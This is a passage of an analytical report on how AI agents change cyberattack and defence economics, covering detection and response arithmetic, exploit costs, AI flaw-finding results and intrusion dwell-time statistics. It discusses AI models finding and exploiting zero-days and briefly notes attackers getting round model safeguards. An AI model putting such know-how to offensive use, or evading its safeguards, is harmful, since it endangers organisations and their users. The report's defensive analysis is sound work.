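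Deterring attackers is not always worth the cost, so the researchers also calculated the defender's lowest-cost plan at different attack costs. At the lowest attack cost they tried, an eighth of their standard value, a defender who could invest only in finding flaws faced an expected compromise time of 0.79 units and a total cost of 6.57, counting investment and losses. A defender who could also invest in repair did best by spending the whole extra budget on it, which reduced these figures to 0.30 and 4.10. By the model's formulas, the attacker still won about 73% of the races, compared with 79% when the defender could invest only in finding flaws, so nearly all the gain came from shorter intrusions.

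This result favours detection and response over prevention when attacks are cheap, but it depends partly on the model's assumptions. The model describes the safeguards on AI systems, such as filters for malicious prompts, and its parameters are illustrative. It considers one opportunity at a time, so repair takes the same time however many intrusions are under way. It also treats harm as proportional to the time the attacker spends inside. This fits an attacker who spies on a company for months, but not one who copies the customer database in the first few minutes and has no further use for the access.

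### A faster attack against the same response

A much older rule deals with harm that comes at the end of a sequence of steps. In the late 1990s the American security author Winn Schwartau proposed that a defence works if its protection time, meaning how long it holds an attacker back, is greater than the time to detect the attack plus the time to respond:

*P* > *D* + *R*

Suppose an intruder needs 60 minutes to get from the first machine to the customer database, and the company takes 20 minutes to detect an intrusion and another 30 to contain it. The company contains the intruder with ten minutes to spare. If an AI agent does the same work in 15 minutes, containment comes 35 minutes too late. Automating the response with a faster SOAR playbook would not stop the agent in time unless the company also cut detection from 20 minutes to less than 15.

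Capita detected the attack fast enough to satisfy the rule but responded too slowly. Its eight-minute detection would have left 21 minutes to respond to an attacker who moved on in 29 minutes, the average for criminal groups.

Schwartau's rule treats each time as fixed, but real times vary a great deal. Suppose detection and response together still average 50 minutes but follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases take less than the average and a few take far longer. A 60-minute attack would then succeed about 30% of the time, even though the defence looks adequate under the rule, and a 15-minute attack would succeed about 74% of the time.

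The inequality does not include the number of attackers. One fast intruder can break a defence that relied on intruders being slow. But a hard barrier makes *P* infinite, so the speed of the attack makes no difference.

### More real alerts among the false ones

Detection time also depends on whether analysts take alerts seriously. In 1999 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson showed that even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when intrusions are rare. Herley's attackers face the same base-rate problem when they look for profitable victims.

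Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, and its detector catches 90% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The results depend mainly on how many of the million are malicious.

| Malicious events a day | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Malicious events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 10 |
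| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% | 100 |

With ten malicious events, an analyst who picks an alert at random has about a 1% chance of finding a real one. Detecting every malicious event would hardly help, because it would add only one real alert. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000. With the same software and 1,000 malicious events, nearly half the alerts are real. More attackers therefore make each alert more likely to be real, which is one of the few ways their numbers help the defender.

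Alerts become more credible, but real cases also rise a hundredfold. The total number of alerts not quite doubles, from 1,009 to 1,899, while the workload can grow much more. If dismissing a false alert takes five minutes and investigating a real one takes two hours, the daily work rises from about 100 hours to nearly 1,900. With eight-hour shifts, the number of analysts needed rises from 13 to about 235.

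Those figures overstate the workload because they count every malicious event as a separate investigation. One intruder may set off dozens of alerts, which software can group into a single case. If the 1,000 events came from ten intruders, with about 100 events each, the company would have ten investigations and would probably notice every intruder. If they came from 1,000 intruders who each did one suspicious thing, it would have 900 investigations and miss 100 intruders. The company could not distinguish these situations by the number of alerts alone. The example also assumes a 90% detection rate, which would fall if agents' work resembled that of staff. At 45%, about 31% of alerts would be real and the company would miss 550 malicious events a day.

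### A response team close to its limit

Whether a team can keep up depends on how near it already is to its capacity. Consider a team that closes cases one after another, at an average of 30 an hour, while new cases arrive at random. The standard formula for such a queue gives the average time from a case's arrival to its closure:

time in hours = 1 / (cases the team can close per hour − cases that arrive per hour)

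At 24 arrivals an hour, the average case takes ten minutes, with two minutes of work and eight of waiting. At 27 it takes 20 minutes, and at 29 a full hour, so about a fifth more cases make the average case take six times as long. Above 30, the backlog keeps growing and there is no stable average. At 36 arrivals an hour, 48 cases would be waiting after an eight-hour shift, and the last to arrive would wait more than an hour and a half.

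More attacks can lengthen the queue enough for an intruder to succeed without moving any faster than before. Take the company that had 60 minutes to stop an intruder and needed 20 to detect one. Suppose its 30-minute response consisted of ten minutes in the queue and 20 to contain the intruder. If other people's attacks, or false alarms about them, raise arrivals from 24 to 29 an hour, the time in the queue rises to 60 minutes and the total from 50 to 100, so an intruder who needs an hour now succeeds.

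With only ten malicious events a day, the base-rate example produces 1,009 daily alerts, nearly all of them false. That is 42 an hour, more than this team could handle. If the company halved its false-alarm rate, alerts would come at 21 an hour and take about seven minutes each. But if malicious events then rose to 1,000 a day, alerts would come at 58 an hour and overwhelm the team again, this time mostly with real cases.

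The steep curve also helps defenders, because adding capacity or removing cases can cut the average time sharply. At 29 arrivals an hour, a second analyst who worked as fast as the first would cut it from an hour to under three minutes. Software that correctly closed half the cases on its own would cut it to about four minutes for the rest. Taking urgent cases first also helps. If five of the 29 hourly cases were urgent and analysts dropped everything else for them, those five would take under two and a half minutes on average.

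Triage of this kind works only while urgent cases are a small share of the total and someone can recognise them. Real delays can also be shorter or longer than the formula predicts. Teams under pressure work harder and close cases hastily, which hides the backlog but lets intruders through. Attacks tend to come in bursts, which cause longer delays than random arrivals would. The number of alerts real teams receive has to be measured, but the arithmetic suggests that a team's spare capacity predicts how it would cope with more attacks better than its average response time in a quiet month does.

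### Layers and repeated attempts

If three independent layers of defence each stop 90% of attempts, an attempt has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, chance of getting through all three. An attacker who tries ten times will almost certainly fail, but one who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). A person would probably give up long before the thousandth attempt, but an AI agent may have no reason to.

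The calculation changes if failed attempts are risky. Suppose each one carries a 5% chance that the defenders notice it and put an end to the attack. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes: it succeeds, the defenders end the attack, or the attacker tries again. The chance that success comes before the end is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%.

The attacker gets about 20 attempts on average instead of 1,000. A fourth layer that stopped 90% of attempts, with no chance of detection, would leave a persistent attacker with a 10% chance of success after 1,000 tries. Against such an attacker, a modest chance of detection at each step protects better than another layer that only blocks attempts.

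The response team has to keep catching failed attempts at the same rate as attacks increase. If it becomes so busy that it catches only one in 200, the attacker's chance of success rises from 2% to 17%. Detection also has to end the attack for good. If the attacker can start afresh each time, with nothing linking the campaigns, 50 campaigns at 2% each add up to the same 63% as before, because detection has only split 1,000 attempts into batches of 20. Detection helps only if defenders use what they learn from a failed campaign to make the next one harder, for example by blocking its tools or closing the route it used. Lockheed Martin's kill chain likewise depends on attackers reusing tools or methods.

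A more basic limit is that attackers can make many of their attempts outside the target's network. Someone who searches for flaws in their own copy of a commercial product leaves nothing in the target's logs, however often the search fails. When Carlini and colleagues' model scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times, no company that runs Linux could have seen it. If an attacker works out how to pass one of the three layers this way before approaching the target, each visible attempt has a 1% chance of success and the same 5% risk of being caught, and the overall chance of success rises from 2% to 17%. Preparing for two layers raises it to 69%.

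The 5% risk therefore protects only the parts of a network that an attacker cannot rehearse, mainly the internal routes that SpecterOps advises companies to remove. An intruder usually has to explore these routes inside the network itself, so monitoring would probably help most after the first break-in, when defenders can see the intruder's mistakes.

Multiplying the three layers' failure rates also assumes that they fail independently, but real layers often share a weakness, as Capita's did. Suppose that in one attempt out of 100 the attacker obtains an account that passes all three layers. The chance of success per attempt rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and such accounts are responsible for ten-elevenths of it. Improving any single layer from 90% to 99% would then make almost no difference. Three products from the same supplier, or three controls that trust the same login system, may work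 more like one layer than three.

Repeated attempts may not be independent either, and assuming that they are can overstate a company's risk rather than understate it. "Stops 90% of attempts" could mean that every attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, as with guessing, or that one company in ten has left a gap and the other nine have not. Under the second reading, if gaps fall independently, a company has a 0.1% chance of having a gap in all three layers. Without a gap in all three, every attempt against it fails, however many the attacker makes. An attacker who tries 1,000 companies once each still has a 63% chance of getting into at least one, but no single company's risk rises with the attacker's persistence. The first reading describes friction and the second a hard barrier. A test that records one attempt against each of many networks gives 90% for both, so distinguishing them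 requires repeated attempts against the same network.

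## How quickly and cheaply exploits are found

The models above depend heavily on what a working exploit costs. For years, people who knew these costs had good reason to keep quiet, because an unreported flaw loses much of its value once the software's maker learns of it. The best evidence from before AI agents comes from one private collection of exploits that its owners let outsiders study.

### What an exploit used to cost

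*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, analyses 207 exploits that one research group built between 2002 and 2016. The study calls the group BUSBY to hide its identity. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so the collection probably resembles what a capable state would hold. It is a poor guide to what ordinary criminals could do, and it leaves out 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share.

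All the exploits used zero-days. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a newly found flaw into a reliable exploit. Almost a third of the exploits took a week or less, and one in ten took more than 90 days. These are calendar days, which sometimes include months when developers had put a difficult exploit aside. BUSBY had no records of how long its researchers took to find a flaw, so Ablon and Bogart asked people in the trade. One company said its average search took about a month, and another estimated two to three weeks.

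Labour cost about $30,000 per exploit, assuming a month of searching, 22 days of building, and a salary of $150,000 plus 40% for overheads. The true average was higher because this estimate excludes equipment and searches that found nothing. Most exploits sold to governments cost between $50,000 and $100,000. Ablon and Bogart attributed most of the price to short supply and the exploit's value to the buyer, and a smaller part to labour.

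Seven weeks of a specialist's time is a lot for a thief robbing one small company, but little for a government. Ablon and Bogart concluded that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. So even before AI agents, attackers were limited less by money than by how few people could do the work and how much each of them could do.

It also took an average of 6.9 years after BUSBY found a zero-day for an outsider to make it public (95% confidence interval, 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so the average is an estimate from a statistical model. Even at the low end of the interval, a company that installed every patch on the day it came out would have been open to these exploits for years.

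In the same records, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the collection in the median calendar year, though the rate varied widely from year to year. The share was below 1% over 90 days and 40% over all 14 years. The yearly figure probably understates the risk. If outsiders found a constant 5.7% a year, the average flaw would stay secret for about 17 years instead of 6.9. Of the 127 exploits with complete dates, 26, or about one in five, became public within a year of BUSBY's discovery.

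*Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, published in Lawfare, an American publication on national-security law, raised a different problem. The data show how often flaws became public, but a government that keeps a flaw secret wants to know whether a rival has secretly found it too. Ablon and Bogart had no data on rivals. They thought the overlap between rivals' flaws might be higher if both sides searched the same places by the same methods, or lower if each side stopped searching a product once it had a few flaws in reserve.

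A low overlap is bad for companies that rely on patches, because the flaws that researchers report and software makers fix are mostly not the ones a secretive attacker holds. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, each side found a small share, so each found mostly different ones. Ablon and Bogart suggested that defenders start by assuming a compromise and limit the damage, much as Microsoft and the NSA had already advised.

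### What AI systems have found

In August 2025 the American military research agency DARPA held the final of a two-year competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the organisers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of real open-source code. Together, the seven teams' systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, for which they supplied 11 patches. The software's maintainers had found and fixed one of the 18 in parallel. In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

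DARPA's average cost of about $152 per task is not comparable to RAND's $30,000. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts as a success any proof that a flaw exists, any patch, any assessment of a bug report, or a bundle of these, and several teams could succeed with the same flaw. The whole round cost $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws, patches included. The systems also only had to prove that a flaw was real, whereas BUSBY had to deliver an exploit that worked dependably on somebody else's computer.

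In May 2026, Anthropic reported results on a larger scale from Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model had found 23,019 apparent flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as high or critical, so the model was more reliable at identifying real flaws than at rating their severity. Anthropic estimated that the 6,202 would yield nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, assuming the unchecked ones are confirmed at the same rate.

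Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic refused to release details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic had a good reason for secrecy, since the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but outsiders are left to trust its totals. If Schneier is right that other models are as good, restricting Mythos did little to keep the ability scarce.

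OpenAI measured the next step, turning a flaw into an exploit. In September 2026 it rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity. This rating applies to a model that can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended systems on its own (Kovacs, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, 2026). *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports results from several tests in which the model had to turn known flaws into working exploits.

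| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Previous model (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| ExploitBench with flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% |

OpenAI added the last test because the model's training data might have included the older flaws. The difference between 100% and 39% suggests that familiarity may have helped a good deal, though the newer flaws may also have been harder. The newer test better indicates what an attacker could do with next month's patches, and the success rate on it rose about sevenfold from one model to the next. During the test, Astra also found and used two unreported zero-days, which OpenAI is disclosing to the maintainers.

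OpenAI ran these tests with its safeguards switched off. The version it sells refuses to write exploits, although OpenAI planned to relax this for vetted defenders. An attacker would have to get round the safeguards or use another company's model.

OpenAI's announcement lists prices of $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $50 per million written, but no price per exploit. An attempt that read five million tokens and wrote one million would cost $100. If 39% of such attempts succeeded, each exploit would cost about $260. These token counts are invented for illustration, and real attempts could use ten times as many. Even then, an exploit would cost less than a tenth of RAND's $30,000, though it would start from a known flaw, while BUSBY started from nothing.

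### Two firms with the same flaws

A case from October 2026 allows a closer comparison with BUSBY. That month the maintainers of the programming language PHP issued emergency patches for two critical flaws. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that about 70% of websites were affected. The security firm Calif had found one of the flaws with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, producing working exploits took two weeks.

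Two weeks is not especially fast, since people built all of BUSBY's exploits and more than a third took less time than that. It is more notable that Calif's researchers started with a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers. AI may do more to increase the number of flaws worth trying to exploit than to speed up an ordinary exploit.

The other unusual feature is that the security company Wiz found and reported both flaws independently, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. BUSBY's records would make this look unlikely, since outsiders disclosed only a small part of its collection in a typical year. One coincidence in very popular software is weak evidence that overlap is rising, but a rise is plausible. If many people search the same code with similar models, they may well find the same flaws, whereas people with their own habits and specialities often did not.

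A higher overlap would help defenders because each flaw that a maker fixed would be more likely to be one that an attacker held, so secret collections would lose their value sooner. It would also hurt defenders, because someone else would be more likely to know already about a flaw that a careful researcher had just reported. The PHP repair took two months of coordinated work by maintainers, researchers and security companies. OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did, so two months was soon enough in this case.

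### How soon attacks follow a patch

These studies show how quickly people and models can make exploits, while time to exploit measures when attackers use them. Mandiant's estimate for 2025 is a mean of minus seven days, but a few extreme cases can shift a mean, so the estimate doesn't show that attackers usually have a week's start. Suppose attackers first used nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. The mean would be minus seven days, although a company that installed each patch within a week would have fixed nine of the ten flaws before attackers used them. Such extreme cases are to be expected, given how long BUSBY's zero-days stayed secret.

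Kutscher writes that attackers now routinely use flaws before a patch exists, so one or two outliers probably don't explain the negative figure. But he also says Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The figure therefore describes attackers who mostly worked without capable agents. It is evidence against the idea that exploits were scarce before the 2026 models, but it cannot show what those models changed.

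Microsoft's October 2026 figure of well below 24 hours and Mandiant's average of minus seven days measure different intervals. Mandiant's average is negative, so it must include flaws that attackers used before a patch was released. Microsoft's interval presumably starts with a public event, such as the announcement of a flaw, and so measures how long companies have to respond once the flaw is widely known. They can patch the system within hours or take it off the internet until they can patch it. Faster patching does not help against flaws that attackers use before a patch exists.

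Even the public announcement may be too late a starting point. Open-source projects usually keep a reported flaw under embargo while a small group prepares the fix in private. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, reported that his AI agents had found an exploit from only a rough idea of what the flaw was about. He could have used it well before the public patch. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes his note, along with a comment by the programmer Simon Willison that such speed looks incompatible with how open-source projects handle embargoes.

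This is one person's experience, and Madhavapeddy is an expert who knew which rumour to take seriously. An attacker would have to sort real hints from idle talk, and Madhavapeddy does not count the rumours that lead nowhere. But testing a rumour takes an agent little effort, so an attacker could test many. If this happens often, the time a company has to patch begins when somebody talks carelessly about a flaw, and the company cannot know when that was.

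### Patches by the thousand

Software makers are now issuing fixes faster than patching deadlines were designed for. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said at the launch of its annual report in November 2026 that large technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

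A company usually installs many fixes in one update, and has to test that update for faults whether it contains five fixes or five hundred. The work therefore grows with the number of updates and products rather than the number of fixes. But each fix also gives attackers a lead to the flaw behind it, so a company that falls behind on updates is exposed to many more flaws than it used to be.

Officials expect this to lead to more attacks. Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but experts had not yet seen exploitation rise with the number of flaws. Attackers may just need time to change their habits. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups, and unlikely that it will change their goals. Attackers may also have already had more usable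 flaws than they needed. The NCSC says that even hackers linked to governments often break in through flaws for which the victim has not installed an available patch.

### Guessing is cheap and checking is not

Agents that search for flaws still waste most of their effort. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 300 runs in which an AI model, Qwen3.8-Flash, searched open-source projects for flaws. The model guessed that something suspicious was a flaw, then tried to find out whether it was right. Checking these guesses took 73.8% of the time. In an average run, the model made 32 guesses, began to check 24 of them, and abandoned 63% of those checks.

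By their measure, checking one guess took 11.1 times as long as making it. That ratio probably applies to checks the model finished, since spreading the checking time over all 24 attempts gives a ratio below four. The figures come from one model, and a second AI system sorted its steps into guessing and checking, so the exact ratio matters less than the finding that checking took longer. A stronger model might make better guesses and give up on fewer checks.

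The researchers used this weakness as a defence by adding to software harmless decoy code that appeared to contain a flaw. With the same budget, five models found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real flaws than without the decoys. When the researchers told one of the agents that decoys might be present, it still found 37.2% fewer. The decoys slowed the software by less than 1%.

Decoys protect flaws that the maker does not know about, which patches cannot do. But they are friction in the sense used earlier, since an attacker with twice the budget would probably recover much of the loss. They also waste the time of honest researchers who search the code as a favour to the maker. The test used models that look for flaws in source code, so it does not show how well decoys would protect commercial programs sold without the source.

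### Defenders search too

Software makers can use the same tools, and according to published figures they have used them more than attackers have. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 148, The Decoder reported. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious, and said the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers did. The British government planned a four-week trial of AI searches on its own networks, then extended it to live systems, where the searches found hundreds of possible problems, some of them critical. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that outside researchers would use its models to test its own defences.

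The NCSC believes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own the systems, can change them, and decide what counts as normal behaviour on them, but that they have to invest to keep it. A company that builds its own software is in the best position to do so. Most companies buy theirs, and when an AI model finds a flaw in it, the discovery helps them only after the maker has fixed the flaw and they have installed the fix.

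Defenders can now find flaws faster than they can check and patch them. In the first month of Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now "the human capacity to triage, report, and design and deploy patches", according to Techzine. Outside firms had checked only 28% of the flaws that the model rated serious in open-source code. Attackers have less to do because they need to confirm only one flaw that works against their target. They can leave the checking to the model because a wrong guess wastes only computing time, but a maintainer who trusts a wrong guess may break software that other people depend on.

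### From a flaw to a break-in

Turning a confirmed flaw into a breach takes further work, which can fail. BUSBY's researchers, who were among the most skilled in the trade, got no further than a first demonstration with 14% of the flaws in their collection. One of their exploits worked in the laboratory but failed in real use. Mythos Preview, likewise, could not exploit the Linux kernel remotely.

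A working exploit also has to match something that the target runs and the attacker can reach. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that some privately held flaws went unused because nobody had a need for them. The attacker then has to get from the first machine to something valuable, which agents have begun to do in tests on simulated networks. Many attackers never need an exploit. Kutscher says that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from basic human and organisational failures. Two-thirds of Mandiant's cases began without an exploit, so cheaper exploits would not have lowered the attackers' costs in those cases.

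## What dwell-time and intrusion statistics show

After an attacker gets in, defenders may still have time to find and evict them before they steal or damage anything. How much time depends on how soon the victim notices and how fast the intruder works. Nearly all public figures on both come from companies that investigate intrusions or sell software to stop them, and each company counts its own customers' cases.

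### Mandiant's median

Mandiant has published an annual median dwell time for more than a decade. Its investigators date the attacker's first access from logs and other surviving traces, then count the days until someone detected the intrusion. The median was more than a year in 2011 and 24 days in 2020, according to Security MEA's *FireEye releases the FireEye Mandiant M-Trends 2021 report* (2021). Kutscher's firm put it at 146 days for 2015. ITWeb's *Global median dwell time declines to just over two weeks* (2023) gave 21 days for 2021 and 16 for 2022. The median fell to a low of 10 days in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

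The latest figure, in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), is based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations into targeted attacks. The data cover only organisations whose trouble was serious enough to bring in outside investigators, so the victims are not a random sample. Google, which owns Mandiant, sells security software and consulting, so it gains when companies worry about intrusions.

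Better detection probably explains some of the fall in dwell time from more than a year to two weeks. But Kutscher (2024), in *M-Trends 2024*, called the 2023 figure a win for defenders while acknowledging that ransomware had helped to bring it down.

### How ransomware shortens the figure

An attacker who wants a ransom has to tell the victim about the intrusion. In 2025 the attacker's message was the first sign of trouble in 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, and in 14% of all its cases. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) reported that median dwell time in 2024 was five days when the attacker announced the intrusion, ten when the victim discovered it, and 26 when an outside party reported it. When the attacker makes the announcement, dwell time measures how long the attacker took to finish, and it would be just as short if the victim had no detection software.

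A change in the mix of cases can move the median while detection stays the same. Suppose ransomware attackers announce themselves after 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14 days, and victims find spies after 30, 60, 120, 240 or 360 days, with each time equally common within its group. The median is 8 days for ransomware and 120 for espionage.

| Made-up year | Ransomware cases | Espionage cases | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
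| First year | 10 | 5 | 11 days |
| Half as much ransomware, same detection | 5 | 5 | 22 days |
| More ransomware, and spies stay twice as long | 25 | 5 | 9.5 days |

The median dwell time doubles in the second row even though victims find every kind of intruder as quickly as before, and it falls in the third row even though they take twice as long to find each spy.

The second row probably resembles what happened in 2025. Spies made up 16% of the groups that Mandiant observed, up from 8%, while the share of groups seeking money fell from 55% to 41%. Mandiant attributes the longer median to the many espionage cases it handled and the many involving North Koreans who got remote IT jobs under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. The percentages fit this explanation, though they count groups rather than cases.

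Victims seem to have become slightly better at finding intruders. In 2025 they detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%, and took about nine days to do so, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). In 2024 they took ten days. The overall median dwell time still rose by three days, so the increase came from cases in which someone else told the victim.

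Sophos, a British security company, reported a median dwell time of two days for 2024, down from four. The drop came mainly from its decision to start including customers who pay it to monitor their networks, according to Channel Insider's *Sophos Releases 2025 Active Adversary Report, ID's Top Risks* (2025).

### Intruders nobody has found

Dwell time can be calculated only after somebody detects the intruder, so the statistics leave out every intruder who is still hidden. The first made-up year had 15 cases and a median of 11 days. If another eight spies had got in and nobody ever found them, the median for all 23 intrusions would be 60 days. Published dwell times are not adjusted for such missing cases, unlike Ablon and Bogart's estimate of how long zero-days stay secret.

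Better detection can therefore increase reported dwell time. A company that finds a spy after 400 days adds a very long case to that year's data, whereas a company that never looks adds nothing. This may partly explain sudden jumps in the regional figures. Security Intelligence's *Nearly Half of Organizations Targeted Again Within a Year* reported that dwell time rose from 172 days to 489 in the Asia-Pacific region in 2017, and from 106 to 175 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Detection in Asia-Pacific is unlikely to have become almost three times as slow in one year. Companies there may have uncovered several old intrusions at once, or the region may have had too few cases for a reliable figure.

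### Devices that EDR does not cover

EDR generally cannot run on the routers and remote-access gateways that connect a company to the internet, or on the hypervisors that let one physical machine host many virtual servers. Some intruders stay on this equipment for a long time. In cases involving the BRICKSTORM backdoor, Mandiant found an average dwell time of 393 days.

Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. When such a company discovers an intruder who arrived 393 days ago, it has no logs from the first 303 days. It may never learn how the intruder got in or what they took, and Mandiant warns that the company may have to assume the worst and tell its customers so. The missing logs also affect dwell-time statistics, because investigators who can date only the earliest surviving trace will record a shorter stay than the true one.

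Smaller companies may keep much less log data. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), its annual study of intrusions, found that missing logs were one of the most common problems in its cases, and that the number of cases with logs missing because of short retention had doubled in a year. Many firewalls kept logs for only seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours. About 29% of the cases involved systems with no protection.

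A team with plenty of analysts would miss these intruders too, because no alert reaches it. The weakness is a gap in coverage, which exists however many intruders a company faces. Scarcity may still have limited the harm. As long as the people who could attack such devices were mostly spies, a company that held nothing of interest to a government could leave its router unwatched at little risk. If agents make such attacks much easier, the same router may become worth attacking. Mandiant recommends measures that do not depend on speed: finding forgotten network devices, watching the traffic around them, and keeping their administrative logs in a central store for at least a year.

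### What happens in 22 seconds

The median hand-off time between criminal groups fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds because the groups changed how they work together. In 2022, the group that broke in often advertised its access on a criminal forum. Now it usually works with a partner from the start and installs the partner's software during the break-in.

The 22 seconds therefore measure how long automated delivery takes, and the second group may not begin work until later. In a 2025 case that Help Net Security describes, about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the first hands-on activity by the second group, which then destroyed backups and deployed ransomware. Hand-offs also occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations, up from 4% in 2022.

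A SOC could still have stopped that attack if it had treated the first alert as urgent. Such alerts look minor because the first group tends to use common tricks such as fake browser updates. Mandiant therefore wants security teams to give routine malware alerts high priority. This has a drawback for a team near its limit, because taking urgent cases first helps only while there are few of them. A SOAR playbook that automatically isolates the machine would avoid the queue.

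The hand-off also shows that attackers can remove most of a delay without AI. A business arrangement and some ordinary automation did it.

### How fast intruders move and steal

CrowdStrike calculates that criminal groups took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system to another in 2025. It describes this as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells EDR and a monitoring service, and short times help it sell both. Its data come from organisations that already have its software and may be better defended than most.

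Average breakout time can also fall because defenders improve, since it includes only intrusions in which the intruder reaches a second machine. Suppose five intruders need 20 minutes to do so and another five need 100, for an average of 60. If defenders learn to shut out any intruder within 50 minutes, the five slow ones never reach a second machine and the average falls to 20, although no attacker has become faster. Nobody outside CrowdStrike can tell how much of the fall from 48 minutes to 29 happened this way.

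Breakout time also misses some of the fastest thefts. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a case in which attackers took over an employee's account and were stealing data from online applications less than five minutes later, without needing to reach a second machine.

Palo Alto Networks announced in its *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) that the fastest attackers now took 72 minutes to get from first access to stealing data, four times as fast as the year before, and attributed the change to AI. The company sells software that automates SOC work, and recommends using AI to contain threats "at machine speed". The full study by its incident-response arm, Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), gives 72 minutes as the figure for the fastest quarter of cases and two days as the median time to theft.

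The fastest quarter of cases reached theft within 285 minutes in 2024 and within 72 minutes in 2025, but even this fourfold change came from a small shift in the cases. The share that reached theft within an hour rose from 19% to 22%. The share that did so within 72 minutes was at least 19% in 2024 and 25% in 2025, so it grew by at most six percentage points. The cutoff for the fastest quarter moved so far because few thefts take between one hour and five.

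The made-up company in the example of Schwartau's rule needed 50 minutes to detect and contain an intruder, which would have been in time to stop at least 78% of the thefts in Unit 42's 2025 cases. Most real victims had days and did not notice the intruder. Sophos found that attackers stole data about 79 hours after the attack began and were detected less than two hours after the theft. Some of those victims probably learned of the intrusion because of the theft or what the attackers did next. Palo Alto Networks writes that the evidence was often already in the logs, spread over systems that nobody had connected.

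In 2025, then, slow detection hurt most victims more than fast attackers did. That is good news for companies, because they can improve their own detection, but attackers' speed still matters. After gaining access, the attackers in Sophos's cases took a median of 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the system that controls accounts in most Windows networks, down from 11 hours the year before. An intruder who succeeds there can get into most other systems, so a company that plans around the theft on the third day may already have lost control of its network on the first.

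Sophos also reports that 88% of ransomware deployments and 79% of data thefts happened outside business hours, which it defines as 8am to 6pm, Monday to Friday. Those hours cover only 30% of the week, so attacks spread evenly through the week would fall outside them 70% of the time. Ransomware groups seem to prefer nights and weekends, but data thieves hardly do. A SOC staffed only during business hours will be closed during most attacks of either kind.

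### Different customers, different intrusions

The four companies are often quoted together as if they were measuring one thing. The table shows how much their samples and measures differ.

| Company | Whose cases | What it sells | Speed in 2025 | Began with an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Organisations that called in its investigators | Investigations; its owner Google sells security software | Median of 14 days to detection | 32% |
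| Unit 42 | More than 750 cases, leaning towards larger organisations | Investigations; its owner Palo Alto Networks sells SOC automation | Median of two days to theft | 22% |
| Sophos | 661 cases, 84% at organisations with fewer than 1,000 staff | Security software and monitoring | Median of three days to detection | 16% |
| CrowdStrike | Customers that run its software; criminal groups only | EDR and monitoring | Average of 29 minutes to a second machine | Not given |

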